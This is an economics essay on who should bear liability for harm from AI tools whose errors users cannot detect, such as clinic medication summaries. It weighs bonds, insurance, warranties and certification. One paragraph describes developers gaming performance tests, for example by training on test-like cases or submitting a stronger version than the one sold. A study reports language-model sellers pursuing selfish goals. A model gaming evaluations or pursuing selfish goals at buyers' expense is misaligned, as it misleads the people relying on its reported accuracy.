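Some of the best evidence on judgment-proof firms comes from oil and gas. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that made it harder for producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. The state passed the law in 2001, and from March 2002 producers had to be covered by a *bond* when they renewed their annual licences. A bond is money, or a promise from another firm to pay, that the state can claim if the producer fails to meet its obligations. The state had already assigned each producer a renewal month, so producers could not choose when the rule first applied to them.

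The table uses figures from Boomhower's online appendix. An *orphan well* is one that its operator has abandoned without plugging. The exit rates are for firms already producing before 1997.

| Outcome | Before the requirement | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms leaving the industry in a year | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| The same, smallest fifth of firms | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| The same, largest fifth of firms | 7.0% | 7.1% |
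| Orphan wells left each month by departing firms | About 16 | About 3 |
| Orphan wells for each lease those firms had operated | About 0.08 | About 0.025 |

The higher exit rates are from the year the state introduced the requirement. The overall rate fell to 5.5 per cent the next year.

Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 per cent per lease, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69 per cent per active drilling rig. The fall in blowouts was 51 per cent when Boomhower used Louisiana, which had no such rule change, as a comparison. The state that changed its rule made other changes to its oil and gas rules around the same time, but most were procedural. The blowout figures cover the whole state, so they do not show which firms improved.

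Oil and gas production fell fairly little as a result. Output from the smallest 80 per cent of firms fell by about 5 per cent, and larger firms with better environmental records took over most of that production. Some high-cost production stopped, but its social cost may have exceeded its benefit.

In the study, small firms changed their behaviour and large firms mostly did not, which strongly suggests that limited assets had been weakening incentives. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that many small drillers cut production and that those with the worst records left the market. The study does not show that liability made everyone more careful, and a similar rule for AI might work mainly by pushing out the users who do the most harm.

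But the firms selling coverage in Texas could check a driller's safety record before setting a price, while a clinic with a high rate of undetected errors may have a spotless record. An orphan well is also easy to find, and the state usually knows who drilled it.

Setting the size of a bond is difficult even when the risk is visible. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that the bonds required in 11 of 13 US states would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well, and recommends varying them with features that affect the cost, such as a well's depth and its distance from groundwater. According to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*, Texas holds $565 million in bonds, while plugging and cleaning up its wells could cost $37.9 billion. That comparison probably overstates the shortfall, because many of those wells have owners who can pay. The bond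 requirement improved what drillers did, but it left taxpayers with a bill for orphan wells that had reached a record $202 million by May 2026, as Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*.

A regulator could similarly base the size of an AI user's bond on the number and purpose of the outputs, but it would be much harder to base it on the error rate.

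### Remedies when the user cannot see the risk

Several rules could put more of a user's money, or someone else's, at risk. It is harder to tell whether they would change the behaviour of a clinic that believes its tool harms one patient in 100,000 when the true rate is one in 1,000.

A minimum-asset rule would not change the behavior of a clinic that expects to pay $10,000 a year, because the clinic will act the same whether it has $400,000 or $2 million. The rule might stop small clinics from using the tool, but regardless of how dangerous the tool was. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but whose expected losses are only about $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude some firms that are willing to pay the expected cost and might take reasonable care.

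A bond has the same weakness if every user pays the same price for it. If the price depends on the risk, the clinic can learn something new about the risk from the price. Compulsory liability insurance can do this too, and it can cover all of the harm.

The usual objection to compulsory insurance is that it can make people careless. Shavell proves that fully insured injurers take the right level of care if insurers can observe it and adjust premiums accordingly, but take no care if insurers cannot. A utility with $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy might skip safety inspections it would have paid for if its own money had been at risk.

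The objection that insurance discourages checking is weaker for tools whose errors users cannot detect. If checking finds only 5 per cent of errors, a clinic was not going to check anyway, so insurance does little to reduce checking further. The premium can still affect how much the clinic uses the tool. A clinic charged $100 per summary would stop using AI for short records, even if it did not know why the premium was so high.

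This depends on the insurer knowing more about the tool than the clinic does, and on how insurers price and monitor the risk. Insurance also doesn't correct for untraced harm. If only a fifth of harms lead to payment, a fair premium is $20 per summary, and the clinic will use the tool for everything.

A tax equal to the expected harm would deal with both problems. Shavell considers a firm with $100,000 whose pollution has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm could not pay for that harm, but it could easily pay a $10,000 tax. The clinic would pay $100 for each summary, so nobody would have to trace any injury, and the clinic would not need to know the error rate.

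To set the tax, the state would need someone to test the tool and estimate the harm its errors do. A flat tax also gives the clinic no reason to check its summaries. If a $6 check found 80 per cent of errors, the state would have to lower the tax from $100 to $20 for clinics that did the check properly, and it would have to find out which ones did.

The remaining option is to hold a solvent partner liable for what the user cannot pay. Under *vicarious liability*, the law already makes employers pay for harm their employees cause. This approach works best when the partner has money and can control the risk. Shavell contrasts a large construction firm, which can supervise a small plumbing subcontractor, with a homeowner who hires a national pest-control company. The homeowner has less money than the company and little ability to judge its work.

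A hospital group that owned the clinic would resemble the construction firm. It could compare errors across dozens of clinics and decide which tools they used. A bank that lent the clinic money could pay the clinic's victims, but it would probably know no more about medication summaries than the clinic did. Making such partners liable also adds defendants and raises legal costs. As Shavell notes, a partner will charge the user for taking on the risk, which leaves the user with even less to lose.

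When a clinic has misjudged its tool's risk, a partner's money helps only if the partner understands that risk better. The developer is the firm most likely to do so.

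## Whether liability on users makes developers improve their tools

The best argument for putting liability on users is that users who have to pay for the harm will pay more for safer tools, and developers will build safer tools to earn the higher price. A clinic can refuse to pay much for a tool that makes errors, even if it cannot catch those errors itself.

Suppose the clinic is strictly liable, pays for every harm, and finds only 5 per cent of errors by checking. With one harmful error in 1,000 summaries, it expects to pay $100 per summary, so it uses the tool only for its 2,000 long records. A new version with half as many errors would save it $50 on each of these, so it would pay up to $100,000 a year more for that version. If the developer has 100 such customers, the improvement is worth $10 million a year to them, which is also the value of the harm it prevents. A developer that could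 halve the errors for $4 million a year would do so, even if no court examined how it built the tool.

The argument depends on strict liability. Under negligence, this clinic owes nothing no matter how often the tool errs, so it would pay nothing extra for a safer one. If checking found 80 per cent of errors, a negligence rule would require the clinic to check, and a better tool would save it money only by making checks unnecessary. Checks would become unnecessary only if the error rate fell below about one in 13,000, and the clinic would then save only the $60,000 it spends on them.

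### When buyers can see how safe the tool is

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, worked out when this argument is correct. Their examples include guns and lawnmowers, which can fling a stone into a neighbour's eye. In their model, manufacturers can reduce the chance that a stranger gets hurt by spending money on safety features, and users can reduce it by taking care. They assume that many manufacturers compete and that buyers can see exactly how safe each product is.

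Hay and Spier prove that if users can pay for the harm in full, making them alone liable gives the best possible result. Users take the right amount of care because they bear the whole loss. They also demand the right safety features, since a feature that costs $10 and prevents $15 of expected harm saves them $5. And they buy the right quantity, because the price plus their expected damages equals the product's full cost to society.

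*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that exempts any of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little in reducing it. But if buyers can see how safe a product is, a manufacturer that faces no liability still loses sales when its product is dangerous.

Even when customers can see how safe a tool is, its developer may not collect the full value of an improvement. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, which bear all the costs of accidents. The provider invests in safety before it negotiates its fees. If an improvement costs $7 million and is worth $10 million to the customers, but the provider can get only half of that value, it will not make the improvement. The customers would be better off if they jointly paid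 for it, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy also finds that making the provider liable instead gives similar results. Who is liable matters much less when both sides know the risk and can bargain over the price.

Some evidence suggests that liability on users affects the firms that make their tools. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied US patents on medical instruments from 1985 to 2005, when many states capped damages for pain and suffering. Patenting was about 14 per cent lower in states with caps. The effect took about five years to appear and was strongest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and small in fields such as dentistry. Galasso and Luo argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that help them avoid harming patients, so capping damages reduces demand for such devices.

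Patent counts, though, do not measure how safe the devices are. Much of the effect came from practising physicians who invent devices and presumably know from their own work what goes wrong. In Galasso and Luo's model, before doctors adopt a device, they know how likely it is to get them sued. The buyer of an AI summary tool usually does not know this risk.

### When the user cannot pay

Users with few assets have less reason to pay for safety, since they will not bear the whole loss. Hay and Spier's remedy is *residual manufacturer liability*, under which the user pays as much as possible and the manufacturer pays the rest. If an error causes harm H and the user's assets are W, then

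user pays min(H, W), and manufacturer pays H − min(H, W).

Suppose a small practice has $60,000 and an error causes $100,000 of harm. The practice pays $60,000 and the developer pays the remaining $40,000. Halving an error rate of one in 1,000 then saves the practice $30 per summary and the developer $20, which together equal the $50 of expected harm prevented. The developer has to add its expected damages of $40 per summary to the price, so the practice bears the full $100 of expected harm per summary when it decides how often to use the tool. The practice will still take too little care, because checking saves it only its own share of the damages. But Hay and Spier prove that no other way of dividing strict liability does better when users are all alike.

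When users differ, making manufacturers cover harm that users cannot pay for can do more harm than good. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine per cent of buyers cause no harm and value the product at $12.99, while the other 1 per cent cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. No buyer can pay for any harm. If only users are liable, the product sells for $10, everyone buys it, and every purchase is worth more than it costs society. If manufacturers must cover the harm, they add the average of $3 to the price, and the harmless buyers will not pay $13. The price then rises to $310, because each remaining buyer causes $300 of harm.

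Something similar could happen if an AI developer charged the same price to clinics that use its tool to draft appointment letters and clinics that use it to draft medication lists. Developers can probably avoid this more easily than gun makers, because many run their tools on their own servers and can charge more for riskier uses.

A second problem arises when manufacturers cannot tell which buyers are solvent. Solvent buyers in effect pay for liability twice, because the price includes other people's damages and they also pay their own. Competing manufacturers attract these buyers with a safer, more expensive product that comes without this surcharge. To keep insolvent buyers from choosing it too, they have to make it safer than is worthwhile. If few users are insolvent, it may be better not to hold manufacturers liable.

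All these results assume that buyers can see how safe the product is. Hay and Spier hold users liable first partly because buyers can observe the product, while manufacturers cannot observe how carefully people use it. Buyers of an AI tool may be unable to see how safe it is, and its developer may be unable to see how carefully they use it.

### When buyers cannot see the tool's accuracy

Now suppose the clinic cannot tell whether the new version of its tool makes half as many errors. It will pay the same price whether or not the developer has spent the $4 million, so a developer that cares only about profit does not spend it. The clinic expects this, so it pays only for the accuracy it would get without the investment.

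In De Chiara and colleagues' model of this problem, an expert chooses between a safe option, such as an established drug, and a risky one, such as surgery. The safe option is worth 0. The risky one is worth V to the expert, but with probability q it turns out badly, harming a third party by H and the expert by a further d through lost reputation or distress.

The expert can buy an AI tool that recommends one of the two options. The tool's accuracy is the probability that its recommendation rests on sound information, in which case it is right. Otherwise the tool hallucinates, and its recommendation is right half the time. A tool with an accuracy of 0.8 is therefore right 90 per cent of the time. Everyone knows the baseline accuracy of the technology, but only the developer knows whether it has paid to raise accuracy above it.

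The expert sees the price, forms an expectation about accuracy and decides whether to buy. After a recommendation to go ahead, the expert can pay k for a check, which exposes a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm. De Chiara and colleagues compare three rules:

- **User liability:** the expert pays for the harm.
- **Developer liability:** the developer pays if the expert followed the tool's recommendation.
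- **Conditional liability:** the developer pays if the expert checked the recommendation, and otherwise the expert pays.

User liability leads the expert to check exactly when society would want it, because the expert receives the benefit of going ahead and bears all the costs, including the harm, the lost reputation and the cost of the check. But the developer invests nothing in improving the tool, for the same reason as in the clinic's case, and the expert correctly expects no improvement over the baseline.

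If the tool's accuracy is public, user liability again gives the ideal result. The expert pays more for a more accurate tool, and the developer, as the only seller, collects the whole gain from improving it.

### The three rules in numbers

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. Going ahead without useful advice yields 4 − 0.3 × 24 = −3.2 on average, so acting on a hallucination costs 3.2. If h is the chance that a recommendation to go ahead is a hallucination, a liable expert who would otherwise follow the tool checks when

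m × h × 3.2 > k.

This has the same form as the clinic's rule for checking, and it holds when accuracy is between about 0.14 and 0.89. Above that range, the tool is right more than 95 per cent of the time, and hallucinations are too rare to be worth looking for. Below it, the tool is right less than 57 per cent of the time, and the expert does not use it because checking would miss too many hallucinations.

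The range shrinks as checks get worse. Checking is worthwhile at some level of accuracy only if

m ≥ k × q(H + d) / (V × [q(H + d) − V]) = 0.2 × 7.2 / (4 × 3.2) = 0.1125.

If a check finds fewer than about 11 per cent of hallucinations, a liable expert never checks.

The next table shows the model's results for two baseline levels of accuracy. Raising accuracy by Δ from a baseline of a₀ costs the developer 5 × [Δ(1 + a₀)]², as in De Chiara and colleagues' example. The surplus is the value of going ahead minus all harm and costs, whoever bears them.

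| Rule | Baseline 0.5: accuracy, checking | Surplus | Baseline 0.8: accuracy, checking | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User liability | 0.50, checks | 1.12 | 0.80, checks | 2.04 |
| Developer liability | 0.63, no check | 0.99 | 0.89, no check | 2.19 |
| Conditional, court can verify what the check found | 0.53, checks | 1.19 | 0.82, checks | 2.10 |
| Conditional, court cannot verify it | 0.63, checks but ignores the result | 0.86 | 0.89, checks but ignores the result | 2.05 |
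| User liability with public accuracy | 0.64, checks | 1.33 | 0.94, no check | 2.22 |

Under developer liability, the expert does not check the tool's advice, because acting on a hallucination brings a certain gain of 4 and only a 30 per cent chance of losing 4. The developer invests in improving the tool, since each improvement lowers the damages it expects to pay. But it invests less than the ideal amount, because it ignores the expert's gains from better advice.

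With no liability, this expert would go ahead whatever the tool recommended, because even a certain failure would cause the expert a loss no greater than the 4 gained. Society would lose 3.2 on average.

### When user liability still wins

At a baseline of 0.5, user liability is better than developer liability because the expert's checks are worth more than the developer's improvements. Developer liability becomes better at a baseline of about 0.65, where the tool is right roughly 83 per cent of the time. De Chiara and colleagues prove that user liability can be better only if it leads the expert to check, and that developer liability is always better once the baseline is high enough. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves.

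In the model, for tools whose errors users cannot detect, the expert never checks if m is below 0.1125. User liability at a baseline of 0.5 then yields a surplus of 0.60, compared with 0.99 under developer liability.

The clinic example supports the same conclusion. If checks find 80 per cent of errors, user liability leaves $200,000 of harm and $60,000 of checking costs a year. If the developer were liable instead and the clinic stopped checking, the developer would have to eliminate about three-quarters of the errors to match that total. If checks find only 5 per cent, the clinic would not check under either rule, so developer liability is better if it leads to any improvement worth its cost.

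Developer liability can keep the main benefit of strict liability on users, which is that the clinic stops using the tool for short records. A developer that expects to pay $100 per summary has to recover that money. If it charges by the summary, the clinic will again use the tool only for long records. A flat subscription would not have this effect, because each extra summary would cost the clinic nothing.

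Conditional liability looks like a way to get experts to check and developers to invest. At a baseline of 0.5, it does best of the three rules if courts can verify what the check found. If they can verify only that a check took place, the expert runs the check, ignores the result and passes the liability to the developer. This resembles the experiment in which people took a bonus for solving a problem themselves and then gave the AI's answer. De Chiara and colleagues find that when courts can verify that a check took place, user liability can beat both alternatives only if courts cannot verify the result and experts have little reputation at stake. They warn that these facts may be hard to prove and expensive to litigate.

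Better checking can also reduce a developer's effort. At a baseline of 0.5, a developer facing conditional liability raises accuracy only to 0.53, because the expert's checks catch 80 per cent of the hallucinations it would otherwise pay for. De Chiara and colleagues show that making experts better at checking can leave accuracy inefficiently low under developer liability too.

The result is stronger for activities that are worth doing even without advice, which in the example are those with at most a one-in-six chance of harm. Under either of the first two rules, an expert who receives a favourable recommendation then goes ahead without checking. User liability therefore doesn't make the expert more careful, and only developer liability gives the developer a reason to invest.

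### Buyers who trust the tool too much

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It also studies a single developer, an AI that gives advice, and a user who may harm a third party, but it finds that full user liability is ideal if the user has no automation bias.

The difference comes from what buyers know. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, the price a user will pay depends on how accurate the user thinks the tool is. An unbiased user judges this correctly, so a developer that improves its tool can raise its price at once. De Chiara and colleagues also find that user liability works perfectly in this case.

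Another difference is that the user tries to learn something the AI does not know, such as whether a treatment would benefit a particular patient, rather than checking for hallucinations. Unbiased users who are fully liable put the right amount of effort into learning it.

Biased users overestimate accuracy, so they make too little effort. Their bias also distorts what the developer can earn from an improvement. Suppose a tool is right 90 per cent of the time and buyers think it is right 98 per cent of the time. Even if the developer made it perfect, buyers would notice an improvement of only two percentage points instead of ten, so the developer invests too little. The developer can also invest too much if perceived accuracy rises faster than true accuracy, for example because buyers read too much into a small gain on a benchmark.

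The first distortion could be very large for the clinic. Suppose the clinic always believes that the error rate is a hundredth of the true one. It uses the tool for all 10,000 summaries and values halving the errors at 50 cents per summary instead of $50. A hundred such clinics would pay $500,000 a year for an improvement that prevents $50 million of harm, so the developer would not spend $4 million on it. If the developer had to pay a tenth of the damages, it would save $5 million by making the improvement, so it would go ahead.

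Obidzinski and Oytana find that sharing liability between developers and users is sometimes better than placing it all on users. A developer that bears part of the harm has a direct reason to raise accuracy. But users take less care when they bear less of the loss and when the tool gets more accurate. The developer pays for part of the harm caused by this reduced care, which can discourage it from improving the tool. Users' effort affects the case for sharing more when their bias is large compared with the tool's true error rate. This effect is close to its maximum for the clinic, which overlooks 99 per cent of the risk.

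Real buyers probably cannot observe a tool's accuracy directly, and many of them probably overestimate it. Either problem weakens the link between what a developer invests in a tool and the price it can charge for the tool.

### Splitting the bill

De Chiara and colleagues also consider shared liability. A larger share for the expert encourages checking, and a larger share for the developer encourages investment, so the best split depends on which matters more. In their example with a baseline of 0.5, if the expert pays for 60 per cent of the harm and the developer for 40 per cent, the expert still checks and the developer raises accuracy to about 0.51. The surplus rises only from 1.12 to 1.15, because the checks leave few harmful errors for the developer to pay for.

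At a baseline of 0.8, the same split does worse than developer liability, because the expert no longer bears enough of the loss to check and the developer does not bear enough to invest fully. A legislature that set one percentage for every AI tool would therefore set the wrong one for some of them.

The expert's and developer's shares of liability can add up to more than 100 per cent of the harm. Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study products such as self-driving vehicles and find that liability above the actual harm can improve welfare by discouraging excessive autonomy, even if it reduces research. In De Chiara and colleagues' example, the expert could compensate the victim in full while the developer paid the same amount to the state. At a baseline of 0.5, this would produce a surplus of 1.19, as much as the best version of conditional liability, and courts would not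 need to know whether the expert checked. But paying twice for each harm would keep some useful tools off the market. The developer would not sell a tool with a baseline below about 0.24, although experts could profitably use one with a baseline as low as about 0.14.

### How far the results depend on their assumptions

De Chiara and colleagues assume that experts correctly predict what the developer will do. Their result on investment is more striking because it does not require anyone to be naive. But the assumption also means that experts choose sensibly whether to check, and a clinic with badly mistaken beliefs would not.

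They also assume a single sale. A developer that wants repeat business has some reason to protect its reputation, but only if customers eventually notice how often the tool fails. A small practice that encounters one harmful error every five years, and may not recognise it, will learn little about the failure rate before the next version comes out.

In the model, a high price does not prove quality, because an accurate tool costs no more to supply to each customer than an inaccurate one. That assumption is debatable for AI, since some developers get better answers by using more computing power for each one. But a developer with a poor tool could still charge the same price and keep the money it saves on computing.

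Both models of AI advice have only one developer. Competition might help if rivals told buyers about each other's weaknesses. Obidzinski and Oytana suggest that a monopolist has no reason to correct buyers who overestimate its product, while a competitor might have one. But if buyers cannot tell which claims are true, they may just choose the cheapest tool.

Finally, both models assume that the user and the developer can pay damages, and neither includes the cost of lawsuits. The case for developer liability is weaker if the developer is a start-up with few assets. Liability can also discourage firms from launching new products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that lawsuits against makers of medical devices appeared to lead to safer devices, but that the defendants and other firms introduced fewer new products in the same categories. It found no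 decline in other categories or in the firms' patenting. Fewer launches could mean that patients waited longer for useful devices, or that firms held back dangerous ones.

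## Warranties, certificates and insurance as substitutes for the user's own knowledge

The clinic would not have to measure its tool's error rate if someone it trusted had already done so. The developer could guarantee the tool, an independent tester could certify it, or an insurer could base its premium on how often the tool fails.

### When buyers cannot judge quality

George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. Sellers of used cars know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. This lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale, and buyers then offer even less.

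Suppose half of all summary tools make a harmful error once in 1,000 summaries and cost $5 per summary to supply. The other half, from careful developers, make half as many errors but cost $50. Each summary of a long record saves a strictly liable clinic $120 of staff time. After expected damages, the careless tool is worth $20 per summary to the clinic and the careful one $70. The clinic cannot tell them apart, so it will pay at most the average, $45. The careful developers cannot cover their costs at that price and leave the market, although their tool creates more value after costs ($20 per summary, compared with $15). This is a different problem from the one in the previous section's model of hidden accuracy, where the developer had no reason to improve its tool, because these developers have already built a better one.

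The buyer of a used car can discover its faults by driving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) introduced the term *credence good* for products that are harder to judge. For example, a driver can tell that a repaired car runs, but not whether it needed the new gearbox. Some economists use the term only for cases like this, where buyers see the result but don't know what they needed. Others use it for goods whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them, such as organic food. A medication summary is closer to organic food, because the clinic may never discover its errors.

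Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested what makes markets for credence goods work. They had 936 students trade for 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. Each buyer was equally likely to need a low-quality or a high-quality service and did not know which, but the seller found out once the buyer agreed to trade. The low-quality service cost the seller 2 points and the high-quality one 6. A service was worth 10 points to the buyer if it met the buyer's need and nothing otherwise. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

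The experiment tried every combination of four conditions:

- **Liability:** sellers had to supply a service that met the buyer's need.
- **Verifiability:** sellers had to charge the price of the service they actually supplied.
- **Reputation:** buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- **Competition:** buyers saw the prices of all four sellers and chose between them.

| Conditions in force | Buyers who traded | Buyers who needed high quality but got low | Share of possible gains achieved |
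| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Liability | 82% | 0% | 84% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | 0% | 92% |

Verifiability failed because sellers nearly always set prices that made the low-quality service more profitable. Standard theory had predicted that it would work as well as liability. With none of the four conditions in force, buyers earned an average of 1.00 point per round, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not make sellers more honest.

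The liability result applies only partly to AI tools, because the experiment enforced liability perfectly. Its software prevented liable sellers from supplying too little, so nobody had to notice a failure, prove it or sue. The sellers also knew exactly what each buyer needed, whereas an AI developer does not know which of its tool's summaries are wrong.

Reputation would probably work even less well for AI tools than it did in the experiment. Buyers there saw their earnings after every round, and they traded in 57 per cent of rounds that followed good service but only 32 per cent of those that followed bad service. A clinic that never discovers an error cannot react to it. Verifiability failed in the experiment, and a developer who proved which model had written a summary would still not show the clinic whether that model was good enough.

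Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran one-round markets with the same costs and values, using language models as some of the sellers. Liability again made the market more efficient, but verifiability did not. When language models played both buyers and sellers, no trade succeeded without liability. Markets did much better when human sellers could choose their model's goal and buyers could see that choice. Sellers whose models aimed to benefit both sides then took customers from sellers with selfish models. Buyers in the experiment could rely on what they saw, but a real buyer would need someone to confirm that the developer had described its model truthfully.

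### Developers that bet on their own tools

A warranty makes the seller pay if the product fails, so it costs more to offer on a bad product. Suppose developers promise to pay $100,000 for every harmful error. The warranty costs the careful developer $50 per summary and the careless one $100. Including the cost of supplying the tool, the total is $100 for the careful developer and $105 for the careless one. The careful developer can now charge less, and the clinic can buy the cheaper tool without knowing the error rates.

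The warranty works only if the errors are discovered. If a fifth of them lead to payment, the warranty costs the careful developer $10 and the careless one $20. Their total costs are then $60 and $25, so the careless tool is cheaper again. A full warranty also removes the clinic's reason to check its summaries.

Leading developers do not offer this kind of warranty in their standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make customers responsible for deciding whether outputs suit their purpose and when a person should review them. The terms warn that factual statements may be false and that customers should check them independently. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of outputs. Thoroughly checking a short medical record costs $23 and the draft saves only $30, so a clinic that followed such terms strictly would gain little from the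 tool.

Developers accept some risks that their customers cannot see. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, include an indemnity that protects businesses building on its models against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. The indemnity has exceptions, including one that depends on what the customer knew or should have known.

A developer's promise to cover copyright claims protects customers against a hidden defect, since they usually cannot tell whether a paragraph copies a protected work. This promise is probably easier to make than one about accuracy, because the developer chose the training data and copyright owners have good reason to look for copying and to sue. The harm from a false statement depends much more on how the customer uses it. An invented drug does no damage in a short story but may kill someone in a medication list. A developer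 that charged every customer the same price for a promise to pay for all inaccuracies would attract the riskiest users.

A company that sells only medication summaries could offer a more sensible warranty, because its customers all use the tool in much the same way. But if it built the tool on another firm's model, it would be guaranteeing something its supplier had refused to guarantee. As long as most developers disclaim accuracy, a clinic can infer little about a particular tool from its lack of a warranty, but if a few such companies offered warranties anyway, clinics could treat the lack of one as a bad sign.

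### What a certificate has to measure

The most useful certificate for the clinic would state how often its tool makes harmful errors on records like the clinic's. Measuring that rate by reviewing 3,000 summaries would cost nearly $70,000, which is too much for one clinic but less than $700 each if 100 clinics shared the cost. Even if the tester repeated the review every quarter, each clinic would pay under $2,800 a year. According to the earlier figures, the information is worth $28,000 a year to a strictly liable clinic that cannot catch the errors itself.

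Making the test accurate is harder. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 summaries and find no harmful errors. That puts the rate below 1 in 1,000 only if they could spot every error. If they spot 80 per cent of errors, the rate could be as high as 1 in 800, and if they spot 5 per cent, it could be as high as 1 in 50. A tester therefore needs cases with known answers, such as scans from patients whose condition was later established.

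Most existing AI standards do not measure error rates against a required level. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for AI insurance by insurers, academics, AI company staff and others, compares four existing standards.

| Standard | Issuer | What it asks for on false or invented output | Required test scores | Revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | A documented process for checking that the system works | No | Probably every five years |
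| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Recommended safeguards, with no certification | No | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | General checks on outputs | No | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Specific safeguards, such as citations, and outside tests | Yes | Every quarter |

Trout and two co-authors of the plan work for the company behind AIUC-1. They disclose this and acknowledge that their standard is more burdensome and changes often. Their basic distinction is still sound, and they compare it to the difference between asking whether a car has brakes and measuring how quickly it stops. A developer could honestly earn a certificate for good management while selling a tool that harms one patient in 500.

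Developers can game performance tests too. A developer could train its tool on cases like those in the test, or submit a version that uses more computing power than the one it sells. An honest result may also stop applying when the developer updates the model, or when a clinic connects it to a different records system. Testers can make gaming harder by using secret cases and running them on the version that customers use. A developer gains nothing by going far beyond a simple pass mark, but publishing the measured error rate would reward further improvement.

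Testers may have poor incentives. A tester that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, and it does not pay when a tool it approved hurts someone. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 UK firms sell AI assurance services, and say that few if any are accredited by the national body.

Buyers of early electrical equipment could not easily tell whether it was a fire hazard, and insurers partly solved this problem by having it tested. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 and wanted strict tests because they would have to pay for any fires. The laboratory's mark became a practical condition for getting insurance, and electrical codes later required approved products. This approach is harder to apply to AI tools because they can change after being tested, unlike an electric lamp, and their failures can go unnoticed, unlike a house fire.

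### From claims to premiums to safeguards

An insurer can learn things about a tool that no single clinic could. Suppose it covers 1,000 clinics, each producing 10,000 summaries a year. Half the clinics use tool A, which makes a harmful error once in 1,000 summaries, and the rest use tool B, which makes one once in 2,000. If a fifth of harms lead to payment, a clinic using A averages two paid claims a year and a clinic using B averages one. These numbers are so small that a clinic using B will often have more claims than one using A. But the insurer sees about 1,000 claims from clinics using A and 500 from those using B, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

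The insurer would probably see the difference even if only 1.53 per cent of harms led to claims, as in the New York malpractice data. It would then expect about 77 claims from A and 38 from B, so it could learn which tool is safer without hearing about most of the harm. This works only if the same share of each tool's errors is discovered. If B made as many errors as A, but they were harder to detect, the insurer would wrongly charge B's users less.

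To turn claims into a premium, Trout and colleagues suggest starting with

severity × probability × exposure,

and then adjusting for the system's design, the industry, the risk of many simultaneous losses and the insurer's profit. For a clinic using A, a paid claim costs $100,000, one summary in 5,000 leads to one, and the clinic produces 10,000 summaries a year. The basic premium is therefore $200,000, or $20 per summary. A clinic using B pays $10 per summary.

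The clinic can act on these prices even if it has badly misjudged the tool's risk. If it believes that only one summary in 100,000 does harm, it will think the premium for A is far too high, but it will still switch to B if B costs less than $10 more per summary. The developer of A then loses customers, so the premium also gives developers a reason to improve their tools.

The insurer can also compare clinics that use the same tool in different ways. It might find half as many claims at clinics that link each drug to its source and check the result. If the links and checks cost $9 per summary and reduce claims by $10, the insurer can offer a discount that makes them worthwhile for the clinic, or refuse to cover clinics without them. The margin is small because most harm never leads to a claim. If every harm led to a payment, the same safeguards would save the insurer $50 per summary.

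The best precedent is probably the study of past malpractice claims in anaesthesia. According to Trout and colleagues, doctors who adopted the resulting practices received premium reductions of 15 to 25 per cent. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other advances in medicine presumably contributed. The precedent is also limited because a death on the operating table is much more likely to lead to a claim than a slow decline after a wrong dose.

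Insurers may not share what they learn. An insurer that discovers that a tool is dangerous can use this knowledge to turn away risky customers and leave them to its rivals. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a common database of AI incidents, but admit that insurers have often kept such data private, as they did for years with cyberattacks.

### Where insurance goes wrong

Insurers make money by reducing claims, and they can do that without reducing harm. For example, an insurer might advise a clinic to keep fewer records, which would make errors harder to prove. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes some insurers that have audited their customers, enforced safety codes and funded research, and others that have encouraged superficial compliance or helped customers hide information. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts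 prevent more losses than customers cause by taking less care once they are insured.

Insurers often use a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, so that customers still have a reason to take care. To keep the clinic checking, the deductible has to exceed the same threshold as damages would. That threshold is $7,500 if a $6 check finds 80 per cent of errors, or $37,500 if only a fifth of harms lead to a claim. If the check finds 5 per cent of errors, the threshold is $120,000, which is more than the harm itself, so no deductible would work.

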